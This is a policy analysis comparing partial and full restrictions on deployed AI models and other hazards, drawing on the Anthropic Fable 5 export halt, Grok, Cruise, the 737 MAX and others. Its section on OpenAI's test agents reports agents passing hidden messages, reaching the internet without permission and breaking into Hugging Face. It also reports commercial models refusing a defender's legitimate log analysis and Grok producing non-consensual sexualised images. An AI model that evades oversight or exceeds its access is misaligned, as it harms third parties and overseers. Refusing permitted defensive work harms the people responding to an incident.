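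The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security pointed out in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Journalists obtained the letter, but the technical evidence behind it stayed private, and much of what is known about the calls comes from anonymous sources with an interest in how they are portrayed. So outsiders can't establish which reason was decisive or whether a halt was necessary. Even if no attacks occurred, that wouldn't show the halt was unnecessary, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it went offline.

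### Restoration in stages

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide with a new classifier.

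The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was more worried about who used the models than about what the models could do. It knew who the approved organisations were, whereas Fable 5 would be open to anyone who could get past its filters.

Each stage followed talks and testing, but it is unclear how much each depended on the results. Lutnick referred to "significant progress" and to an evaluation of the risk of diversion, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how the original concerns were resolved. Government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier is unlikely to be the only reason the government changed its mind.

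The government also obtained promises from Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments. The order thus served both to restrict a model and to bargain with its developer. An outsider cannot tell whether Fable 5 came back because it had become safer or because Anthropic had become more cooperative.

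Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers one technique, so it isn't an estimate of e, which in the decision model is the share of total harm that a restriction prevents. The company also acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 notifies the user when this happens and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

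Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measures the filter's side effects. On its software engineering test, Fable 5 solved about 65 per cent of tasks in June and 54.8 per cent after its return. Nearly all of the loss was in finding faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 70 to 50 per cent. On a separate test of professional office work, the score only fell from 43.6 to 43.3 per cent. The filter therefore made Fable 5 less useful to programmers, while most other users would hardly have noticed it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos.

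### The missing nationality check

The order was formally a partial measure, since Americans could have kept both models. Anthropic already had some ways to apply it selectively. It blocked access from inside China, and Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* describes how it had begun asking some users for government identity documents. But a block by location does not exclude a Canadian living in Ohio, and a driving licence does not usually prove citizenship. Anthropic would also have needed to check people who used its models through other companies' products, and it could not build all of these checks in an evening.

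Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 gone for everyone and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. Politico's report that officials had asked for full withdrawal before they sent the letter gives this some support. If so, a working nationality check would have left them with a partial restriction they did not want. If they mainly feared foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick wrote, the check would have kept the service running for Americans, and its absence turned a restriction into a shutdown.

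Export law may have been the quickest power available, but it was a poor fit. Mayer Brown, a law firm, explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had consistently not treated remote use of software as an export. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later. They had lasted 18 days, less time than Judge Lin took to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Anthropic obeyed at once despite the legal doubts, so a narrower order with firmer legal grounds would not have taken effect faster.

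### What a middle measure could have been

A few weeks before the shutdown, the government made a much smaller request, asking Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company from Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly complied. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the government had also threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access.

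Anthropic carried out a small step promptly and refused a large one, as advocates of graduated restriction would predict. But removing one customer from a restricted programme is very different from withdrawing a flagship product three days after launch, and Anthropic disputed the danger only in the second case. Removing the customer did not end the government's concern either. The NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

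According to Sacks, Anthropic could either fix the bypass or take the model down on 12 June. The fix took more than two weeks, so with a deadline of 90 minutes, or even a whole afternoon, withdrawal was the only real choice. A useful middle measure had to be something Anthropic could do that day and maintain while it worked on the fix. The table compares four candidates.

| Measure | Available on 12 June? | Danger it addresses | Main weakness |
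|---|---|---|---|
| Send all of Fable 5's coding requests to a weaker model | Probably | The bypass | Programmers lose the benefit of Fable 5 |
| Withdraw Fable 5 but leave Mythos 5 with approved partners | Yes | The bypass | The public loses Fable 5, and a partner could still leak access |
| Remove suspect organisations from Mythos 5 | Yes | Chinese access to Mythos | The bypass remains |
| Block foreign nationals only | No | Use by foreign military intelligence | Americans could still misuse the bypass |

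Sending coding requests to a weaker model looks like the most workable option, because Fable 5 already redirected blocked requests and code should be easier to detect automatically than bad intentions. According to Mercor's figures, Opus 4.8 solved 45 per cent of the software tasks, about 20 points less than the original Fable 5, which suggests roughly how much performance programmers would have lost. They lost it anyway during the shutdown, when Opus 4.8 was among the models still available to them, and everyone else lost Fable 5 too.

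Leaving Mythos 5 with approved partners would have spared defenders two weeks without it. The government had already approved a list of 111 organisations, and its order of 26 June created much the same arrangement. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, before any general release. A company can impose such a limit far more easily before the public has the product. But officials who suspected that one of Anthropic's partners was leaking access to China would have had good reason to review the list first.

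None of these measures would have come much sooner than the shutdown did. Bessent heard about the bypass on Thursday, and the public lost Fable 5 on Friday night. If Anthropic had agreed to a restriction at 1 p.m. on Friday, it would have taken effect at most nine hours before the shutdown. The officials acted within about a day, on evidence that many security experts considered weak, whereas the case for partial measures assumes that decision-makers without them will wait for strong evidence. The shutdown mainly hurt Anthropic and its customers, which may have made the officials less hesitant. Fable 5 was also too new for many businesses to depend on it.

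Anthropic had more to lose, and it behaved as O'Brien and colleagues expected a firm to. It could also have used a middle measure before anyone else, because Amazon had told it about the bypass before the government became involved. If it had redirected coding requests then, officials might have had no reason to demand withdrawal. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have avoided the order. But that is easy to claim in hindsight, and we can't test it with one case.

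Whether a partial restriction would have delayed a necessary shutdown depends on which danger was real. If the bypass offered only what other models already offered, no shutdown was necessary. If it gave access to Mythos's abilities, redirecting all code would have blocked that access about as well as a shutdown, as long as testers confirmed over the weekend that nothing got through. But if a Chinese group was using Mythos, any restriction on Fable 5 would have given only false reassurance. Officials and Anthropic could have chosen sensibly among these measures only if the government had explained which danger it meant.

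They also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on what it adds to existing tools. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe class of bypass as soon as it confirms the severity, but the published outline gives no score at which Anthropic would withdraw a model.

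## Other partial measures against deployed AI systems

Neither Anthropic nor the government tried a partial measure before Fable 5 went offline, and one episode cannot show what usually happens when a deployed system causes harm. The broadest evidence comes from Perez, who studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of incidents, which is direct evidence on whether people more often do too little or settle for half-measures.

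### What 1,213 incidents show

The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, and Perez set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. He then used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the other 1,400 from reports, with neither model shown the other's answers. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

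In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nothing interrupted the harm. Private organisations such as developers stopped the system in 76 cases, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, platforms or cloud providers in 34, and an automatic cut-off inside the system in 32.

In 80 per cent of incidents the two models agreed about what stopped the system, and in 60 per cent they agreed about whether a stop was feasible. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often agree. The disagreements do not threaten the main result, because Perez assumed that a stop had occurred when his other rules could not settle a disagreement. The opposite assumption would raise the share of incidents without a stop to 86 per cent. Shared mistakes are harder to rule out. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult,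 and changed the coding in five.

The main problem for the dispute about partial measures is that Perez recorded who stopped a system but not how much of it they stopped. He counted a stop when an Italian court found that the delivery company Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory and had to change, just as he did when Microsoft withdrew Tay completely. He did not count software patches issued after the harm, or withdrawals made once the harm was over. A shopping mall in Silicon Valley took its security robots off patrol within days after one ran into a small child in 2016, and that incident is among the 972.

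The data therefore can't be used to separate partial stops from full ones. They show that people rarely interrupt a reported harm while it is happening, which is closer to what supporters of graduated restriction fear than to what opponents fear. But they can't show that overreliance on partial measures is rare, because a company that added a weak filter the next day and then did nothing more would also be among the 972.

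In 340 of these cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not, and a milder measure might have persuaded them to act. It would not have helped in the other 632. Perez judged that 506 of those lacked a legal or institutional power to require a stop, and 126 lacked the technology for one. Among the systems that acted with little supervision, such as self-driving cars, the technology was nearly always what was missing.

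The boundary between the two groups is unclear. If a company could have switched off its own system but nobody could compel it to, one coder might call the stop available and another absent. The two models put 273 incidents on different sides of that boundary. Perez also had a rule that harm from deepfakes and other AI-made content spread through platforms showed a gap in the law. So the 340 cases, about 35 per cent of those without a stop, are only a rough guide to how often the supporters' argument applies.

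The database also omits most dangers that someone stopped without publicity, because a restriction that works may leave no harm to report. A researcher could learn more by recoding the same incidents to list each measure separately, with its date and how much of the service it affected. For now, the best evidence about the order of measures comes from a few well-documented cases.

### Grok's image tools

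Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests publicly on Musk's social network, X, and privately through its own app. Around the start of 2026, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

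On 9 January X limited the image tools to paying users, although whether users paid had little to do with how dangerous they were. Ashley St Clair, who had spoken out about images of herself, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified and that the limit was "not effective at all". A payment record might help police identify an abuser, but only after the abuse, and only if the victim reported it.

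X announced stricter limits five days later. According to the German broadcaster DW, Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers, and X would block some image generation by location. At its average rate over the 11 days the Center studied, Grok would have made another 1.4 million sexualised images between the two announcements. The true figure was probably lower because many users had lost access, but the published counts do not show how much lower.

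On 9 January, X could have disabled all photo editing and left the rest of Grok running. This would still have been a partial measure, but a much more decisive one than the paywall. The five-day delay is therefore evidence against starting with a weak restriction, but not against graduated restrictions in general.

### Tests of Grok after the new limits

The stricter limits greatly reduced what Grok posted in public but had less effect on what it would do in private. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals, as Euronews (2026) reported on 21 January.

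Nine Reuters reporters ran a more systematic test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

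The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show how Grok would have handled the worst requests. They also didn't test Grok before the limits took effect, so their figures don't show how much the limits achieved. However, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly the same requests, so a filter that blocked them was evidently feasible.

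X's limits reduced some harms more than others. Stopping the public posts spared many people from having strangers see and copy the images, but it did little for someone whose colleague made an image in the app and passed it around the office. An official who looked only at X's public feed could easily have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Some officials' responses fit this concern. The British regulator Ofcom called the new limits "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission was more cautious and opened an investigation on 26 January. Ofcom also continued its own investigation and published an update in October (Ofcom, 2026). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December, when X had been operating under its own limits for almost eleven months. That week, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break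 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asked whether Europe needed more rules or needed to enforce the ones it had.

### Countries that blocked first

Indonesia and Malaysia had already gone further than X by becoming the first countries to block Grok, according to *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (Ang, 2026). Malaysia had tried warnings first and found that Grok's safeguards relied mainly on users to report abuse afterwards, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, the day after X's stricter limits. All three governments said their blocks were temporary and would end once xAI and X complied with local law.

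Indonesia kept its block for three weeks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), then restored access on conditions. Business Today (2026) reports that officials promised to test X's claims and to suspend Grok again if they found further violations. This threat was more believable than most because the government had just carried it out. But Indonesia restored access even though AI Forensics had published evidence eleven days earlier that the limits did not fully work.

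X introduced the stricter limits within days of the first two blocks. But Britain, India and the United States were also investigating, and X was facing worldwide publicity, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which pressure led X to act.

Italy had used the same approach three years earlier. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout the country, much as Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 to comply with an order about foreigners. In April the authority listed what OpenAI had to change. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step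 in which users confirmed their age.

The authority kept investigating after the service came back, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The sequence was a full national block, then conditions for return, then a penalty, which is nearly the reverse of an enforcement pyramid.

In 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured some of the block's side effects by comparing the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet restrictions rose at the same time, so the block became less effective, at least among people with technical skills.

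These cases weaken the claim that only partial measures are easy to reverse. Governments imposed full blocks, obtained some changes and restored service within a month. But each block applied in only one country, and the governments did not bear the developers' losses. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy acted, so few hospitals or banks could have depended on it. The same order today would disrupt far more, and the authority might hesitate to issue it.

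### California's limit on Cruise robotaxis

The clearest example of a regulator moving from a partial measure to a severe one is also from 2023. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 18 August, a day after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its active fleet immediately. Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet* quotes the DMV as saying that the limit would last until the DMV finished its investigation and Cruise took corrective action. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 100 at night, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise to Cut Self-Driving Taxi Fleet in Half After Crashes*.

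Cruise defended its record in KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, saying that its cars had met emergency vehicles in the city more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of the year. The department reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits after its investigation.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, effective immediately. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had at first shown them video that ended before the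 dragging, but Cruise disputed this account.

Even this suspension was partial, because Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver and the order did not apply in other states. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that the company then voluntarily stopped all its driverless cars, saying it wanted to earn public trust. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

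The fleet limit had been in place for 45 days when the car dragged the pedestrian. Halving the number of cars probably prevented about half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, a more predictable effect than most AI restrictions have. But it did not change the software, so each remaining car was as dangerous as before. A full suspension in August would have prevented the injury from the dragging.

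Supporters of graduated restriction can answer that if the department's only choices had been suspending Cruise and doing nothing, it might have done nothing after the August crash, and twice as many cars might have been on the road in October. They can also point out that the department took about a day to request the mild measure but 22 days to impose the severe one after the October accident, which was much worse. This fits their prediction that officials use small measures sooner, and both decisions involved the same regulator and company. The dispute about the video may account for some of the difference, though, because the department could not act on footage it had not seen.

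Regulators sometimes restrict a system without taking any cars off the road. Perez describes the federal recall of two million Teslas in December 2023 over Autosteer, a feature that helps to steer the car. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions. After further crashes, federal officials opened an inquiry the following April into whether the update was adequate. To avoid false reassurance, a regulator needs to tie its limits to an investigation of the original fault, as Cruise's did, and then check whether the remedy worked, as Tesla's did.

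### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

X and California had days or weeks to respond. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did most of the damage in three days. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Although the model was under test rather than in general use, the case gives unusually detailed evidence about a partial fix that failed.

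OpenAI's technical report describes several early warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents overloaded and crashed an internal software service.

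As a limited step, OpenAI then took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, the agents found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the attempt to stop the messages had not fully succeeded.

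OpenAI's managers repaired the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests as though that had dealt with the danger. This is close to a pure case of false reassurance, and it arose partly from poor communication, because the people handling the July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is still reviewing how it missed the signs. If the managers had known what the internal team saw in May, they might have kept the tests offline.

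Nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered it to stop during the attack, because nobody knew where the agents came from. Even a government with a full range of graduated restrictions would not have known whom to apply them to. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had contained the intrusion but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, while investigating a new alert on its own network.

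Other companies' partial measures also hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. To reconstruct what happened, its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models they tried first refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own servers. Restrictions that slow attackers can also slow people responding to an emergency, when delays do the most harm.

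OpenAI's full shutdown took ten days, longer than the attack, even though the company owned the model, controlled the weights and had no outside customers to disconnect. It began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down and had locked away the weights. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version it had missed.

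Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that he was not sure why leading AI companies did not routinely examine their agents' logs. OpenAI says the monitoring in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, and it has promised more monitoring of internal tests. An automatic monitor that paused the agents on 8 July would have been a small step but would have prevented more harm than a complete shutdown on 19 July.

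### Removing a dangerous ability

Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before release, for instance by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. If this lowered a new model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 per cent, and the previous model had scored 30 per cent, it would undo only a sixth of the new model's gain.

If a model scored 80 per cent, attackers could still do more or less than 80 per cent as much harm. They could do less if the tasks the model lost were the most dangerous ones, and more if they can try again when the model fails. Removing the obvious training material also doesn't guarantee that a model has lost an ability, since a model that is good at programming in general may work out much of the rest.

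This kind of restriction matters most for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove a separate filter but doing so doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired. However, users can train the model further on material about cyberattacks, and the developer can't strengthen the restriction in copies already downloaded.

Even complete closure may not end the harm when users can go elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, a notorious website for fake sexual images, shut down in 2025, soon after it became clear that a federal law against such images would pass. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared activity on three other forums with the level expected from those forums' other pornographic sections. After the closure, people shared and requested more fake images than expected, and some forums gained new contributors.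 The study could not separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, and the increase elsewhere may have been smaller than the activity that ended. The findings are still a reason to doubt the simplest version of the decision model, which assumes that a full shutdown prevents all of the harm.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the sequence in each case. The dates run from the first measure to the next significant change.

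| Case | First measure | Time to the next | Harm in between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, 2026 | Image tools for paying users only | 5 days | Subscribers could still make sexualised images | Stricter limits, which testers still got past |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Full national block | 3 weeks | Unknown | Access restored on conditions |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Full national block | 4 weeks | Brief disruption to programmers | Access restored after changes, later a fine |
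| Cruise in California, 2023 | Fleet halved | 67 days | Car dragged a pedestrian | Permits suspended, business later closed |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | Known weaknesses repaired | 2 weeks | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Tests and then models shut down |

In all three cases that began with a partial measure, serious harm followed before anyone took a stricter one, as opponents of graduated restrictions would expect. But the delay did not come from a rule requiring them to escalate one step at a time. California could have suspended Cruise in August, and X and OpenAI could have done more on the first day. They underestimated the remaining danger or gave more weight to the downsides of a stricter measure.

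New harm or outside pressure seems to have driven the later steps more than planned reviews did. California had promised to investigate, but the suspension came after another accident. OpenAI restarted its tests once, then stopped them again after a new alert. A fixed date for deciding whether to lift or tighten each restriction might have helped, if someone had collected the evidence in time.

Partial measures were not always quick, either. Limiting Grok's image tools to subscribers cost X little, but the company first let users generate millions of images over more than a week. Low cost makes early action easier but does not guarantee it, especially when others bear most of the harm.

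These five cases are a poor sample because they all made news. Companies constantly block accounts and adjust filters, and outsiders rarely hear about it unless something goes wrong. Suppose companies impose 1,000 restrictions and 20 fail. If journalists report 15 of the failures and only 5 of the successes, 75 per cent of the reported restrictions will be failures, when the true failure rate is 2 per cent. A full shutdown of a popular service makes headlines whether it works or not, so a comparison based on famous cases will tend to make partial measures look worse than they are.

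## Partial measures in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and banking

Most of the evidence about Grok, Cruise and OpenAI's test agents comes from journalists and the companies. Older industries have better records because official investigators can obtain internal memos, interview staff and work out what a regulator knew when it decided. In four well-documented failures, involving an airliner, a nuclear reactor, a diabetes drug and a bank, the regulator chose a partial measure and the danger proved greater than officials had assumed.

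### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing had not told pilots about. The software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

By 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, knew that one bad sensor could cause this and had decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software. It could have grounded the plane until the redesign was finished. Instead it issued an emergency directive that told airlines to add instructions for regaining control to the flight manual, but did not mention MCAS.

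Some evidence suggested that pilots would cope. A briefing for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) records that the previous crew to fly the Lion Air plane had similar problems, controlled it by hand and landed safely. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, later told congressional staff that pilots were part of the system and that the agency relied on them.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA engineers estimated in December that if Boeing never corrected the software, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year lifetime, even with the directive in force. The committee's Democratic majority accused the FAA of gambling with public safety, since this amounts to a crash every two years.

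That average, however, is for a future fleet of 4,800 planes. If the risk was the same for every plane in every year, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of service by a single plane. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. At that rate, a fleet of 350 planes flying for the eight months until then had about a 2 per cent chance of a crash. This is high for aviation, but it helps to explain why officials thought a temporary measure would be enough.

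The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly. If one crew in four failed to, the expected number of crashes before July would be about 0.6. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds that FAA guidance allows, and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. The FAA therefore overrated its directive while Boeing held evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

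The directive also had no expiry date. In late November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks. Six weeks passed without one, and nothing required the FAA to reconsider whether the planes should fly. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of them between the two crashes, so the number of people at risk grew while the partial measure was in force.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that FAA engineers recommended grounding the plane, though other data suggested that the two crashes were unrelated. Shepardson, a Reuters journalist, reports that a draft analysis from 12 March implied a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days. By that evening China, Britain, Germany and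 many other countries had grounded the plane. The FAA did so the next day, after Boeing showed it how closely the two flights matched. The grounding ended on 18 November 2020, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

The directive came nine days after the first crash, the kind of speed that supporters expect of partial measures. But the grounding took another 18 weeks, and 157 people died in that time. HSToday reported that a government watchdog found the FAA's steps after the crashes followed its normal process, so the fault probably lay partly in the process. Outsiders cannot easily check how the engineers got their figures. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* quotes a critic who complained that the agency refused to discuss the figures with the National Academies panel that reviewed its method.

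### The Davis-Besse reactor

In 2001 a US nuclear plant found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape, and if the backup systems then failed, the core would probably melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they did not need to. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

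GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and that a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. It also reports that NRC staff concluded in September that the plant met only one of five safety principles. The staff drafted an order, and the agency's executive director, Travers, told the commissioners in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* that the staff intended to make the plant shut down by 31 December.

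At the end of November the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The company offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand, and to shut the reactor down for inspection by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One official regarded the measures as "window dressing", because such a small temperature change would hardly slow a crack's growth in seven weeks. Staff did think the operator would make a difference, but later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

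NRC officials held back from ordering the shutdown partly because they believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the reactor down and inspecting it. The staff also calculated that seven more weeks of operation would add a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage, ten times the limit suggested by one of the NRC's guidelines. GAO's consultants found that even this estimate was too low, because the staff had left out corrosion by the boric acid in the cooling water.

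After the plant stopped in February, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. The NRC later put the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 0.6 per cent. If that risk was spread evenly over the year, the chance during the seven weeks was roughly 1 in 1,200, about 160 times the original estimate.

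Nobody was hurt. The plant stayed closed for two years, but the acid had been causing damage for several years, so an earlier inspection would have avoided little of that closure. The compromise added seven weeks of a danger that nobody had measured correctly. But unlike the FAA's directive, the compromise set a shutdown date, and FirstEnergy kept to it. If the NRC had accepted the cooler temperature and the operator without setting a date, the reactor would have run until the end of March.

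Officials disagreed about the motive. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, the NRC's inspector general found "strong justification" for an early shutdown and thought the agency had largely wanted to limit the cost to FirstEnergy, which had warned of the expense and of possible power shortages in Ohio. In *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that one of the inspector general's five findings was partly correct and the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could not settle the question because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it decided.

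### Troglitazone

American regulators approved troglitazone, the first of a new class of diabetes drugs, in January 1997. *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction* reports that 1.9 per cent of participants in clinical trials had shown raised levels of a liver enzyme, a sign of possible liver damage. Sales began in March. The first warning about liver failure came on 27 October, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required one on the drug's label, according to *The Pioglitazone Trek via Human PPAR Gamma*.

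Glaxo Wellcome withdrew troglitazone in Britain on 1 December 1997, about two months after launching it. The FDA kept the drug on sale and had changed its label four times by June 1999. The changes called for more frequent liver tests and eventually reserved the drug for people whom other treatments had not helped enough. Officials believed that some of these patients had no good alternative, and in March 1999 an advisory panel voted 11 to 1 to keep it available. Two similar drugs, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, came on the market later that year and appeared safer for the liver. Troglitazone left the American market in March 2000, nearly 28 months after the British withdrawal.

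The label changes could protect patients only if doctors did the tests. In 2001 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues published a study of about 7,600 patients. Even after the repeated warnings, fewer than half had a liver test before starting the drug, and fewer than 5 per cent had all the recommended tests by the third month. *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003) reported similar rates at a veterans' medical centre, where 40 per cent had the first test and 6 per cent had the full series.

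Suppose a full series of tests would prevent 80 per cent of liver failures and an incomplete series would prevent none. If 5 per cent of patients have the full series, testing prevents 4 per cent of liver failures. The 80 per cent figure may be too high, because some patients' livers failed within a month of a normal result.

Doctors had little experience of liver failure to prompt them to test. One published estimate put reported cases at 1 in 40,000 patients on troglitazone, so a doctor with 50 patients on the drug had about a 1 in 800 chance of ever seeing one. At the veterans' centre, 54 per cent of patients on rosiglitazone had all their tests. Rosiglitazone required less frequent testing, which may have helped, but by then doctors had also heard that troglitazone could cause liver failure.

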